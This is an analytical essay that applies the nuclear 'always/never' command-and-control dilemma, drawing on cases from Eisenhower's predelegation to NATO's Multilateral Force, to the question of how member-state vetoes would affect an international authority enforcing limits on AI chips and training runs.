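# The always/never dilemma in member-state control over international AI enforcement

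## What is the always/never dilemma, and why would it arise for AI enforcement?

The always/never dilemma is a problem in the control of nuclear weapons. A state that depends on these weapons needs them to work every time its leaders give a valid order, even while those leaders are under attack. It also needs them never to go off otherwise, whether through an accident, a forged message or an officer acting alone. The political scientist Peter Feaver described the problem in his 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians*, and Arceneaux (2023) writes in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that nuclear weapons "should always launch when ordered, but never without proper authorisation". Each requirement is easy to meet alone, but it is hard to build one control system that meets both. A state that stored its warheads in pieces at the bottom of a mine would run almost no risk of an accidental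 launch, and a state that gave every missile crew an unlocked weapon could count on somebody being able to fire.

In general terms, the always requirement is that a control system must carry out every properly authorised action, even under attack or obstruction. The never requirement is that it must prevent every accidental, unauthorised or abusive action. Both requirements would also apply to an international authority with the power to enforce limits on advanced AI. Its member states would want it to stop anyone who broke the limits, but they would also want to be able to stop it. A state with that power may use it to shelter a violator, or may be the violator itself. Feaver used these terms for missiles, so applying them to such an authority is an analogy. Nobody has built one, so claims about how it would behave are based only on designs.

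### Positive and negative control

Specialists divide the machinery of nuclear control in two. Negative control covers the devices and procedures that stop anyone from using a weapon without authorisation. Positive control covers whatever makes sure that the weapon will fire when the order comes. A state's answer to the always/never problem, as Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, describes it, is the balance it strikes between them. (NC3 is the usual abbreviation for nuclear command, control and communications.)

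The best-known instrument of negative control is the permissive action link, a coded lock built into the warhead. An operator has to enter the right code before the weapon will arm, and the lock allows only a few tries. It delays a commander who has decided to start a war on his own and doesn't have the code. Narang notes that these locks only delay use, although modern ones are hard to bypass. Because the lock depends only on the code, it also delays a loyal commander whose government is trying to order him to retaliate but can't get the code to him after an enemy strike has cut his link to the capital.

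Procedures involve the same trade-off. In one of Arceneaux's two examples, leaders give lower-level commanders, in advance, the ability to use nuclear weapons. The state can then respond faster, but fewer layers of authorisation stand between an officer and a launch. In the other, leaders keep the weapons under close oversight, which protects against unwanted use but slows the response and leaves the arsenal more exposed to a first strike on the weapons or the leadership. Arceneaux writes that measures that make an arsenal more reliable *can* weaken its safety, while measures that make it safer *very likely* reduce its reliability. Leaders may mix the two approaches, but in his account no mixture removes the trade-off.

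A designer also has to decide what happens to the weapon when central command stops communicating. Narang says a force "fails safe" if it can't be used without central input, and "fails deadly" if whoever holds it can still use it. He also describes forces that "fail impotent", meaning that they fail safe when the government needs to fire them.

The severity of the trade-off depends a good deal on the communications link between leaders and the locks. If that link is hardened and redundant, a valid order will probably get through, so leaders can keep the locks on for longer with less risk that they will be unable to act. Better communications therefore help with both requirements, though Narang thinks few states can afford a system as good as the American one. Governments have accordingly struck the balance differently. Some leaders keep the ability to act to themselves until late in a crisis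 (assertive control), while others give it to subordinates beforehand (delegative control).

### Four kinds of enforcement

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review, covers forty-nine proposals for international AI bodies. Many of these bodies would only provide expert advice or a forum for discussion. Those with enforcement powers rely on four kinds.

The mildest measure is inspection, in which inspectors would visit data centres, audit AI developers and test their systems against agreed standards. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and his co-authors proposed an authority that could do this and also restrict how far a company deploys its systems. According to the review, Ho and others proposed a governance organisation that might rely on states' own reports, or might detect and inspect large data centres itself.

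Restricting chips goes further, because nobody can train an advanced AI system without them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out a scheme based on an agreement that Scher and others proposed in 2025. States would prohibit any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. They would move all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, fit monitoring mechanisms to the hardware, and track chip production so that new chips went only to those sites. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks governments could track new production because a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. If states stopped trusting the monitoring, they could as a last resort switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. Each government would apply the rules at home, under international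 verification. An authority that could itself order the chips to be switched off would have considerably more power.

Economic penalties work from outside a country's borders. The review describes a plan by Trager and others in which an international organisation would certify whether each jurisdiction meets agreed standards of oversight. Certified states would put up trade barriers against jurisdictions that fail and against those whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. Without the second provision, a developer could route its product through a friendlier country.

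The last resort is physical or cyber disruption, such as cutting a data centre's power, sabotaging its software or destroying the building. Nindler's proposed enforcement agency would in extreme cases rely on Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, which lets the Security Council authorise military force. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy want a watchdog with the legal power to intercept and halt unlawful attempts to build artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). Barnett supposes that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a small number of states that refuse to comply, but he is less hopeful if those states already hold a large stock of untracked chips.

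### Why members would fear both misuse and paralysis

Each of these powers could fail in either direction.

| Kind of enforcement | Wrongful action | Failure to act |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Inspectors pass a company's or an army's secrets to a rival | A government keeps inspectors away from the one site that matters |
| Restriction of chips | A false alarm or a stolen key stops lawful computing across a country | A prohibited training run carries on to the end |
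| Economic penalties | A bloc uses certification to shut out a competitor's products | The violator's trading partners decline to apply the barriers |
| Physical or cyber disruption | An attack hits a lawful site and starts a war | The violator finishes its system while members argue about evidence |

The proposals already reflect a fear of wrongful action. Trager and others leave most monitoring to national regulators, partly because international monitors might spread industrial secrets. Barnett expects that some governments will keep AI chips in sensitive military data centres and will not want foreigners to track them. Enforcers could also make honest mistakes, because a monitoring system has to distinguish training from inference (running a finished system), and permitted training from prohibited training, without looking too closely at what the owner is doing. Turchin and others favoured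 a UN-backed control agency with much tighter and swifter powers, but a government asked to join could reasonably take as a warning their own description of it as "functionally equivalent to a world government designed specifically to contain AI".

Members fear paralysis because they limit their own AI development in exchange for the same restraint from others. A state that slows its development risks falling behind its rivals, and Barnett concludes that lasting restraint of almost any kind requires states to verify one another's conduct. If the authority fails to act against a member that cheats, a member that kept to the limits may be worse off than it would have been with no agreement at all, because it slowed down while the cheat moved ahead.

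Delay can do as much damage as refusal. According to Barnett, training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (specialised processors), but only a few are needed to run it. An enforcer therefore has a large, conspicuous target until training ends. After that, the model is a file that anyone can copy, and Barnett thinks other states might never be able to confirm that the owner had deleted every copy. The cluster needed to reach a given level of ability is also shrinking. Barnett cites estimates that improved methods cut the computation required by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A training run that takes 30,000 GPUs today would take 10,000 a year from now at the low end of that range, and 500 at the high end. The estimates vary widely, and the argument depends on dangerous systems continuing to need large clusters for training. As long as they do, an authority that acts six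 months late may be able to enforce very little.

Each member government has both fears. It could be the authority's next target or the victim of someone else's violation, so it would like a veto for itself but would be uneasy about the other members' vetoes. The veto plays the role of the permissive action link. It is meant to let a member block an abusive action, but a member can also refuse consent to protect itself or an ally. The veto then still works as designed, but it protects a defector, meaning a state (or an actor it shelters) that breaks the agreed limits.

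The analogy with nuclear weapons fits less well here. A nuclear state has one chain of command, so "properly authorised" has a fairly clear meaning, and the holder of the codes wants the weapons to work. Rival states dispute who may authorise an action, and a holder of the codes may want the system to fail, so the always requirement is harder to meet than it is for a missile force. The never requirement is often less severe, because a government can recover from an unjustified inspection or switch its chips back on, but nobody can undo a nuclear detonation. The comparison fits physical disruption best and inspection least well.

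The central question for any design of this kind is whether a veto strong enough to disable the authority would leave it too weak to act against defectors. The answer depends partly on what the veto covers, since the power to block a single inspection is much smaller than the power to shut down the whole enforcement system.

### International AI enforcement at the end of 2026

Governments have so far agreed to much less than any of this. In late September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, and a channel for telling each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the US statement refers to "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, and the Chinese statement refers to AI. Both governments announced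 a further exchange for November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Even the incident channel needs work before the US and China can use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the modest results of the September summit might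 already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

The next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, made no progress toward an enforcement body. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump told the assembled Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. However, he also told Fox News that he and Xi Jinping both wanted moderate rules for safety and would work on them together. Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and he listed this among the trip's major achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such an agreement gives no outside body any power over either leader.

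The United States, however, already uses one of the four kinds of enforcement every day, on its own. On 16 November its Commerce Department tightened export controls to stop Chinese firms from reaching advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Shipments of those chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now require a licence, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. These controls serve American policy rather than a common limit on AI, and China has no vote on them and can only retaliate. Its commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. When the United States widened its export restrictions in September 2025, according to CNA, China answered within weeks with sweeping controls on rare earths, and both governments then shelved their measures under a truce that runs until 10 January 2027.

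## How have nuclear states balanced reliable use against unauthorised use?

Nuclear states differ widely in who can fire their weapons and at what point in a crisis they become able to. The crew of a British missile submarine on patrol has everything it needs to launch, even in peacetime. India's armed forces operate the missiles and aircraft, but civilian agencies have kept the warheads for most of the country's nuclear history. Yet both governments say that only the prime minister may authorise a nuclear strike, so official policy is a poor guide to how either system would work in a war.

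### Assertive, delegative and conditional control

Feaver classified these arrangements as assertive or delegative control, according to whether leaders or their subordinates hold the ability to fire as a crisis develops. Subordinates can have this ability without the authority to use it. A British submarine commander who can still contact London has no authority to start a nuclear war, but he and his crew could physically do it.

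Arceneaux (2019), in *Beyond the Rubicon*, objected that this scheme treats a state's arrangement as fixed. Soldiers have to deliver the weapons, so any state that means to use them must at some point give soldiers the ability to do so. States differ in when they do this. Narang, whose earlier work relied on the two types, came to the same view that year.

Arceneaux's *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* therefore uses a third type, conditional control, for states whose leaders keep tight control of the weapons in peacetime but, early in a crisis, give others the ability to use them. Delegative control then covers only states that give others this ability in peacetime. Arceneaux identifies a state's type from three kinds of controls. Administrative controls determine who gives orders and who can act without them. Physical controls determine where a weapon's parts are kept and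 whether the warhead is fitted to its missile. Technical controls are locks and codes.

| | Delegative | Conditional | Assertive |
|---|---|---|---|
| When subordinates become able to fire | In peacetime | Early in a crisis | Late in a crisis |
| Administrative controls | Field commanders can launch | Centralised in peacetime, decentralised in a crisis | Centralised until late in a crisis |
| Physical controls | Weapons complete and fitted to missiles or aircraft | Parts separate but close together | Parts separate and dispersed |
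| Technical controls | Few or none | Locks that officers can bypass | Extensive locks |
| Main danger | Accidental or unauthorised use | Unintended escalation | Decapitation |

An assertive system is vulnerable to decapitation, an attack that kills the leaders or cuts them off from their forces, because nobody else can act. A delegative system survives such an attack, but depends almost entirely on the professionalism of the officers who hold the weapons.

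Arceneaux argues that conditional control, a compromise meant to keep weapons safe in peacetime and usable in war, moves the danger to the changeover between the two. An enemy who sees crews fitting warheads to missiles can't tell whether they are taking a precaution or preparing to attack, and may decide to strike first. The armed forces also rapidly gain influence over nuclear decisions, so political leaders may find it harder to back down. All of this happens when everyone is short of information. Narang adds that the units receiving the weapons may never have handled them before.

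Narang's own scheme has four points of handover, because some states might wait until the middle of a war. His main example is Israel in 1973, when the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, apparently ordered some movement of nuclear forces that he wanted the United States to notice, hoping to get conventional arms. Narang doubts that Israel gave anyone the ability to fire. He also notes that states at opposite ends of his scale need similar equipment. A government that hands over its weapons in peacetime, as the United States did with much of its force, has to be very sure of its people and procedures. China, which plans to hand over only with the order to launch, needs communications that will still work after a nuclear attack, and it reportedly practises fitting and releasing warheads under those conditions. States that can't afford such systems have to choose a moment in between.

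### Locks, crews and separated parts

The permissive action link, a coded lock, lets a government separate possession of a weapon from the ability to use it. Leaders can send weapons to the forces that would fire them and withhold the code until well into a crisis. This helps meet the never requirement but makes the always requirement harder to meet, as already described.

Governments have struck this balance differently. Britain fits no such locks to its submarine missiles. Its defence ministry argued in 2007 that the locks are "not relevant" in a submarine because so many people have to act together to launch a missile. When outsiders asked for more civilian oversight, naval officers replied that the country should trust them. The United States ordered locks for its weapons in Europe sooner than for its missiles at home. The US Department of Defense's August 1963 memorandum *Permissive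 link for Minuteman* put off a decision on fitting them to Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, until officials had considered a feasibility report.

Physical separation also guards against unauthorised use, without electronics. If the explosive core is in one building and the detonator in another, under different agencies, a rogue officer needs accomplices in both. But authorised use also requires both agencies to cooperate, and an enemy may destroy the stores or the roads between them before the parts are brought together.

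A two-person rule requires at least two people to take part in every sensitive step, such as opening a store, moving a weapon or arming it. It protects against a single officer who is disloyal, deranged or mistaken. It reduces reliability less than a lock does, because both people are normally on the spot, though a valid launch can now fail if one of them refuses or is dead. The rule offers much less protection against a group. If a whole crew believes that its country is under attack, requiring two or even ten of them to agree may be little safer than requiring one. Pakistan tries to reduce this risk by screening the people who work in its nuclear programme. Every two years it examines their finances, associates, political affiliations and mental health.

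### Eisenhower's orders in advance

None of these safeguards helps if the president is dead. In May 1957 Dwight Eisenhower approved a measure that let senior commanders use nuclear weapons without consulting him when an attack left no time to do so. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, count up to seven commanders who held such authority between his presidency and Gerald Ford's.

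The detailed instructions took three more years to settle. The text, published in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001), listed the events that would allow a commander to act: a submarine firing missiles at the United States, an attack from the air on a major American force, a major assault on foreign territory that such a force occupied, or a nuclear attack on the United States. The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor. Eisenhower tightened the wording of the drafts himself because he worried that an officer might assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

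Apart from its references to missiles, the wording still didn't say whether an attack on American forces abroad had to be nuclear. Burr concludes that if Soviet and allied armies had overrun the American forces in West Germany with tanks and infantry, the commander in Europe could have decided on his own to start a nuclear war.

The case for advance delegation is that it leaves an enemy with much less to gain by killing the president. Feaver and Geers think it is safer than the alternatives. The legal line of succession runs through members of Congress and the cabinet, few of whom would be ready to manage a nuclear war. An automatic transfer of command to the military might not be constitutional. Written orders let the president limit the delegated authority and take back control when communications return. They also cost almost nothing, while a communications network that could survive any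 imaginable attack would be ruinously expensive.

Advance delegation doesn't work if a lock can block it. A commander who is meant to act when he can't reach Washington must already have everything he needs to give a valid order, which means he can also give an invalid one. As Feaver and Geers observe, nobody below him could tell the difference. The arrangement depends on his honesty and judgement. Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Soviets massing aircraft for an attack, he would hit them on the ground. The conditions for delegated use that Eisenhower later approved all required the enemy to have attacked first.

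Eisenhower's successors kept his delegation of nuclear authority to commanders but seem to have worried about it. Documents released in 1998 suggest that Kennedy and Johnson continued his instructions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. By 1968 one plan provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. Johnson's advisers recommended changing it so that commanders could respond to one country alone and a conventional attack would not trigger a nuclear response. The government reportedly planned to revoke at least some of the delegation in 1976, but whether any of it remains in force is secret.

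US presidents accepted advance delegation most readily for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-tipped missiles for shooting down bombers. There was very little time to use these weapons, and because they would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada, a mistake was less likely to start a war. The same distinction between defensive and offensive action comes up in proposals to delegate powers for AI or cyber emergencies.

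### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union guarded against decapitation with a partly automatic system called Perimeter, often known in the West as Dead Hand, which entered service in the mid-1980s. As former Soviet officers have described it, the General Staff would switch the system on during a crisis. Sensors would then monitor for the light, radiation and ground shocks of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, while other equipment checked whether the links to the high command still worked. If there were explosions and the high command had gone silent, a small duty crew in a deep bunker gained the ability to launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio firing orders to the missiles below.

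Perimeter served the always requirement. It would have allowed retaliation after the leaders were dead without giving every missile crew the ability to fire in peacetime. It may also have helped a little with the never requirement, since a leader confident of retaliation has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. But the crew's power to launch would have depended partly on sensors and communications equipment. A real explosion combined with a broken link could have given the crew that power while the leaders were alive and wanted to wait.

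It is less certain how much the crew could decide for itself. Some accounts describe the system as almost fully automatic, while according to others, Soviet leaders rejected a version without people in it. Secrecy also limited the system's value as a deterrent, because it could hardly deter an American president who had never heard of it. But announcing the details would have shown his planners what to attack. Feaver and Geers describe the same difficulty with advance delegation.

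Russia still keeps central control of its nuclear weapons in peacetime, with arrangements to loosen it quickly in a crisis. Arceneaux classes it as a conditional state in his 2023 paper. It stores warheads apart from its ballistic missiles, and early in a crisis it would probably move them from twelve central stores to the bases and remove the coded locks.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and have fought each other several times, but they have made very different choices.

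India is the standard example of assertive control. Arceneaux describes four steps towards readiness: arming the weapons, dispersing them, fitting them to missiles or aircraft, and releasing them to the military. The prime minister's office must authorise each one. At least until the mid-2000s, the Department of Atomic Energy held the explosive cores, a separate defence research organisation held the triggers and detonators, and the armed forces held only the delivery vehicles. Anyone who assembled a complete weapon would probably still need a code from the civilian leadership to arm it.

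These arrangements protect the never requirement about as well as any state has managed, but they also keep the military at a distance from weapons it would have to use under extreme conditions. The post of head of India's nuclear forces command rotates among the three services, and many of the command's leaders go on to another post in their own service. Its officers need permission from the top even to coordinate with the civilian agencies. Verghese Koithara, a retired Indian vice-admiral, thinks no other nuclear state has sidelined its military to this extent. India can accept slow preparation more easily than some states because it plans to retaliate after an attack, and retaliation doesn't have to be immediate.

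Pakistan expects that it might quickly lose a conventional war with India. From 1998, India spent an average of about $44 billion a year on its armed forces, while Pakistan spent about $8 billion, and several of Pakistan's main cities are close to the border. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who worked in Pakistan's nuclear organisation, told Arceneaux that Indian forces would break through decisively within one or two weeks. Pakistan therefore threatens to use nuclear weapons on the battlefield and has built a short-range missile, Nasr, for that purpose. The threat has little credibility if India can stop the missile units from firing by cutting their communications.

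In peacetime, Pakistan's controls are much more like India's than this threat would suggest. It stores the cores and detonators separately, keeps warheads apart from missiles, and requires two or three people for each step towards use. It uses home-made locks with twelve-character codes. But the separated parts may be within ten kilometres of one another, or even on the same site, and teams at the bases can probably bypass the locks. Khan wrote that the custodians must be able to launch "even if orders from the NCA [National Command Authority] are not received". Narang warns that in a war Pakistan might have ten thresholds for nuclear use instead of one, because each brigadier with a Nasr battery would have to judge for himself whether the state's survival was at stake.

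The United States tried to share technology for protecting nuclear weapons with Pakistan. Pakistan was reluctant to adopt it because it feared that American components would make its arsenal useless, according to *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (Arceneaux, 2015). A lock protects a state against its own officers, but the supplier may have kept a way to use it to disable the state's weapons. A government that has to fit foreign-designed controls to its AI chips as part of a control system shared by several states would have reason for the same suspicion.

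The evidence is thin in places because neither India nor Pakistan publishes its procedures. Much of what outsiders know comes from retired officials, who may have reasons to give a particular impression. Indian officials benefit from stressing civilian control. Pakistani officers reassure foreigners by saying that the weapons are secure, and strengthen deterrence by saying that units in the field could fire them without orders. The claim that officers could put the codes together at military bases rests on a 2004 statement. Narang admits that researchers, himself included, have often inferred a state's command system from its nuclear strategy.

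The classifications have also changed. In 2015 Arceneaux called Pakistan's system strongly delegative, and he now calls it conditional. India's actual practice may be changing. It is introducing missiles in sealed canisters with the warhead already fitted, which removes the physical separation of warheads and missiles that its system has relied on. Its submarines will carry only these missiles. Indian officials told Arceneaux that codes and strict procedures would preserve civilian control. Narang is less sure, and thinks India might hand over control of its submarine weapons as soon as a boat goes to sea.

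### Why states choose differently

In *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (winter 1992–93), Feaver predicted that civilian leaders will delegate control of nuclear weapons if their relations with the armed forces are stable, because they can trust their officers. They will keep control themselves if there have been coups or if leaders have politicised the army to control it. He also predicted that a state will delegate more the more it fears that an enemy could quickly destroy its weapons or its leaders. Feaver derived both predictions from general principles because reliable information about new nuclear states was scarce.

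South Asia fits the first prediction badly. India's army has never attempted a coup, so the prediction was that India would delegate control of its weapons, but it keeps them under the tightest civilian control. Pakistan has had four military takeovers, so civilians there should have kept tight control, but they have not. Part of the reason is that the theory assumes civilians decide whether to trust soldiers, while Pakistan's army has itself run the programme for most of its history. Even under a civilian prime minister, the law has allowed the country's most senior officer to take over as head of the command authority if others judge the prime minister to be "incapacitated or compromised".

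The prediction about time fits the evidence little better. India borders two nuclear powers whose missiles could reach it within minutes, yet it has not delegated. Pakistan plans to hand over its weapons early, but Arceneaux finds that it designed this plan mainly to stop an Indian invasion, rather than to protect the arsenal from a surprise nuclear strike.

Narang looks instead at what a state wants its weapons for. A state that uses them to deter a conventional invasion needs them ready early, while one that only means to retaliate can wait. This explains Pakistan and China but not Britain and India, which both plan to use nuclear weapons late yet have placed them at opposite ends of the scale. The approach is also somewhat circular. If researchers have inferred command systems from strategies, a close match between the two partly results from that inference.

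According to Arceneaux, a state's choice depends first on whether it has a neighbour whose conventional forces could overwhelm it. If it does, and its rulers are secure at home, it delegates control in peacetime, as France did during the Cold War when it gave its First Army the ability to use short-range nuclear weapons against a Soviet advance. If its rulers instead face both that threat and the risk of a coup or rebellion, they compromise on conditional control, as Pakistan has. Rulers who face only a domestic threat choose assertive control. Where neither threat is serious, the outcome depends on how much independence the armed forces already have, which is a great deal in Britain and very little in India.

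By Arceneaux's count, this explains nine of ten cases. That is impressive, but with so few cases, a new judgement about one or two secret systems would change the score noticeably, and he has already revised his judgement about Pakistan. Someone else might also have coded some of the inputs differently. For example, he treats Cold War Britain as safe from a superior neighbour because the English Channel and allied armies stood in the way of Soviet forces.

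States seem to have guarded most heavily against whichever threat their rulers feared most, sometimes their own army, rather than looking for the technically best balance between reliability and safety. Members of an international AI authority would probably do the same, with the added difficulty of disagreeing about where the threat lay.

### Two governments and one missile

The systems described so far have a single government at the top. Eisenhower faced a harder problem while drafting his instructions, because many American weapons were on allied soil. At a meeting in June 1958, his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that the instructions were bound to leak and that allied governments might then try to restrict the use of the weapons or even expel American forces. According to Feaver and Geers, Eisenhower remarked at the same meeting on the weakness of coalitions. He decided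 to keep the instructions secret from the allies.

Secrecy could not prevent unauthorised use where allied crews would fire the missiles themselves. Between 1959 and 1963 the United States stationed 60 Thor missiles in Britain, 30 Jupiters in Italy and 15 in Turkey. Under the agreements, the host country's air force would operate the missiles, while American personnel kept custody of the warheads. The American and British governments had agreed in 1958 that any Thor launch would be a joint decision. A British officer held the key that started the launch and an American officer held the key that armed the warhead, so neither could fire the weapon alone.

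Each government could therefore prevent a launch it opposed. But a valid launch now needed both governments to agree and both sets of orders to arrive in the few minutes before Soviet missiles could hit the launchers, which stood in the open. For an AI authority, the nearest equivalent would be an action veto, which would let a member state block one particular enforcement action.

The American key depended on the handful of Americans guarding it on a foreign base. They could stop an officer from making a mistake, but they would have had little chance against a host government that had decided to take the warheads. Kennedy took the risk of an unwanted launch seriously during the Cuban missile crisis. On 22 October 1962 the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered that nobody was to fire the Jupiters without his specific authority, even if the Soviet Union attacked the missiles. The American custodians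 were to destroy the weapons or make them inoperable if anyone tried to fire them without that authority.

Some allied fighter-bombers stood on alert with American nuclear bombs already loaded, which caused a similar worry. Members of the congressional committee on atomic energy asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of those bombs, according to a summary of the records that OpEdNews reposted. American law barred the government from giving another country control of a nuclear weapon, and Kennedy wondered whether the arrangements complied.

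Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more weapons to the European allies until plans for coded locks were under way. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, officials had in mind the dangers of "an ally seizing a weapon" and "a psychotic attempt to fire one". Kennedy's June 1962 order, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands. It covered American units' weapons as well as allied ones, so distrust of allies can't have been the only motive. By March 1963 the lock programme had the highest national priority, according to the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*.

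The locks made the American veto much stronger, since a government that seized a weapon would not be able to use it. The Italian government wanted "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory, but an American code could only reassure Italy that nobody would fire without Washington's consent. The code gave Italy no way to refuse if Washington wanted to fire.

### The Multilateral Force

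The Multilateral Force was an attempt to share control among many governments. The Eisenhower administration proposed a NATO missile force in December 1960, and Kennedy's officials developed this into a plan for 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles. Participating countries would own and pay for the ships together. Sailors of several nationalities would serve on each ship, so that no government could withdraw one and keep its missiles. American supporters hoped above all to give West Germany a part in nuclear defence that would make a German bomb unnecessary.

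Firing would have required the American president's consent. In the 1963 talks, the American side also proposed requiring the agreement of the other main participants, which would have given each of them a veto. Some West German officials preferred a majority vote, at least later on, arguing that the Soviet Union would not much fear missiles that a single hesitant member could block. A national force never has to meet the always requirement in this form, where one government's refusal can stop the weapons from firing even if every officer is loyal and every link is intact.

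In December 1964 the British government made a counter-proposal, the Atlantic Nuclear Force. It would have combined British and American submarines and British bombers with a smaller fleet of jointly crewed weapons. The United States, Britain and, if it joined, France would each have had a veto over firing and over any change in the rules of control. Other members could also have had a veto, either individually or as a group. The veto over rule changes was important because a state that can block only a launch may lose that power if the others later vote to change the rules.

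The American veto was the main point of dispute. If it stayed, the allies would be paying for missiles that they could never fire without American consent, when the United States already had thousands of its own. French president Charles de Gaulle doubted that any American president would risk American cities to defend Europe, so he saw no value in a force that depended on an American president's decision. In January 1963 he rejected the plan in favour of French weapons under French command. Some American officials tried to answer such objections by suggesting that the veto might one day lapse. Lyndon Johnson, then vice-president, said in Brussels in November 1963 that the fleet might move towards European control as Europe became more united.

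The suggestion that the veto might be temporary caused more trouble with other governments. Many in Britain were alarmed by anything that might eventually bring West Germany closer to control of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union said that the scheme would spread nuclear weapons to West Germany. Congress would have had to change the law before a president could give up the veto. American officials were in effect telling some allies that the veto was temporary and others that it was secure.

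By the end of 1964 Johnson, now president, had told his officials to stop pressing the allies to accept the plan. West Germany was the only large European country that really wanted it, and he didn't want to fight Congress for a fleet that most of Europe doubted. The Soviet Union also made clear that it would not sign a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons if the treaty allowed such a force, and the United States wanted the treaty more than the fleet. Cost, doubts about the ships' military value and the wish for an agreement with Moscow all contributed to the plan's failure, along with the veto. Since the force never existed, nobody learned how a system with so many vetoes would have performed in a crisis.

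NATO settled for consultation, setting up the Nuclear Planning Group in 1966 so that allied defence ministers could see American nuclear plans and help write the guidelines for using the weapons. The allies gained influence over the plans, but the American president kept the codes for the American weapons.

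## What can a member state's veto stop, and what does it cost in reliability?

NATO governments argued about vetoes over firing shared missiles and over changing the rules for controlling them. Members of an AI authority could hold either kind of veto, as well as the power to switch off the whole authority. These powers differ a good deal in how much they reduce reliability, and the reduction depends partly on what happens when members can't agree.

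### Three kinds of veto

The draft treaty by Scher and others, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes a simple example of an action veto, the power to block one enforcement action. An Executive Council would approve challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. The council would at first include only the United States and China, and it could act only by consensus. If China refused to let inspectors into one of its data centres, that inspection wouldn't happen, but monitoring would continue everywhere else.

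A shutdown veto lets a member disable the authority's entire enforcement system. Suppose the authority monitors AI chips over a network, and each member holds a key that can disconnect the whole network. A member that used its key would end monitoring of every member's chips, including its own. A member could achieve the same effect more slowly by blocking the authority's budget, which also needs consensus under the draft treaty.

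A renewal veto lets a member end a rule, licence or mandate by refusing to renew it. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change the limits on training immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, so either government could end an emergency limit by withholding approval.

A veto's effect depends on what happens by default when members don't reach the required decision. The draft treaty gives the American and Chinese governments vetoes with opposite defaults. If they disagree about inspecting a suspected site, it stays closed to inspectors. But a training run of more than 10²² operations, about a week's work for sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, so the developer would have to wait if either withheld it.

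| Veto | Default outcome that leaves a violator free | Default outcome that restrains a violator |
|---|---|---|
| Action veto over an inspection | No inspection takes place without every member's consent | The inspection goes ahead unless members agree to stop it |
| Shutdown veto over a monitoring network | Chips keep running, unmonitored | Chips stop until members restore the network |
| Renewal veto | An emergency limit on training lapses | A licence to run chips lapses |

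If an inspection goes ahead unless members agree to stop it, a single member can no longer veto it. A member keeps the other two vetoes under either default, but the default changes what they do. A designer therefore has to choose the default outcome as carefully as the voting rule.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The British and American governments each held a key to the Thor missiles. They might disagree about whether to fire, but neither expected to be the target. If an AI authority gave the United States and China a veto each, its most important potential targets could block enforcement against themselves. Nuclear planners who worry about a missing key usually have in mind a dead officer or a broken radio link, and can prepare for these with spare officers and radios. Such backups don't help when a state uses its veto to protect itself.

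Enforcement is also continuous, whereas a nuclear force may wait for decades without a launch order, and the decision to use it might take a few minutes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a control regime that would operate every day, with on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared workloads to check that the owner had described them honestly. Under the draft treaty, governments would also update their chip registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Most of these steps need the cooperation of the government hosting the chips. That government can obstruct the authority without a formal veto, for example by delaying an inspector's visa or taking a month to replace a broken camera.

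Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about the worst case. They argue that if monitoring leaves too much doubt, shutting down the facility remains a reliable last resort, because when chips are concentrated in monitored buildings, an operator can cut the power to all of them from a single point. But they assess only technical feasibility and set aside disputes about sovereignty. A host government that wanted a prohibited run to continue could expel the inspectors and keep the power on, and the data centre would keep working unless its chips had something like a warhead's coded lock.

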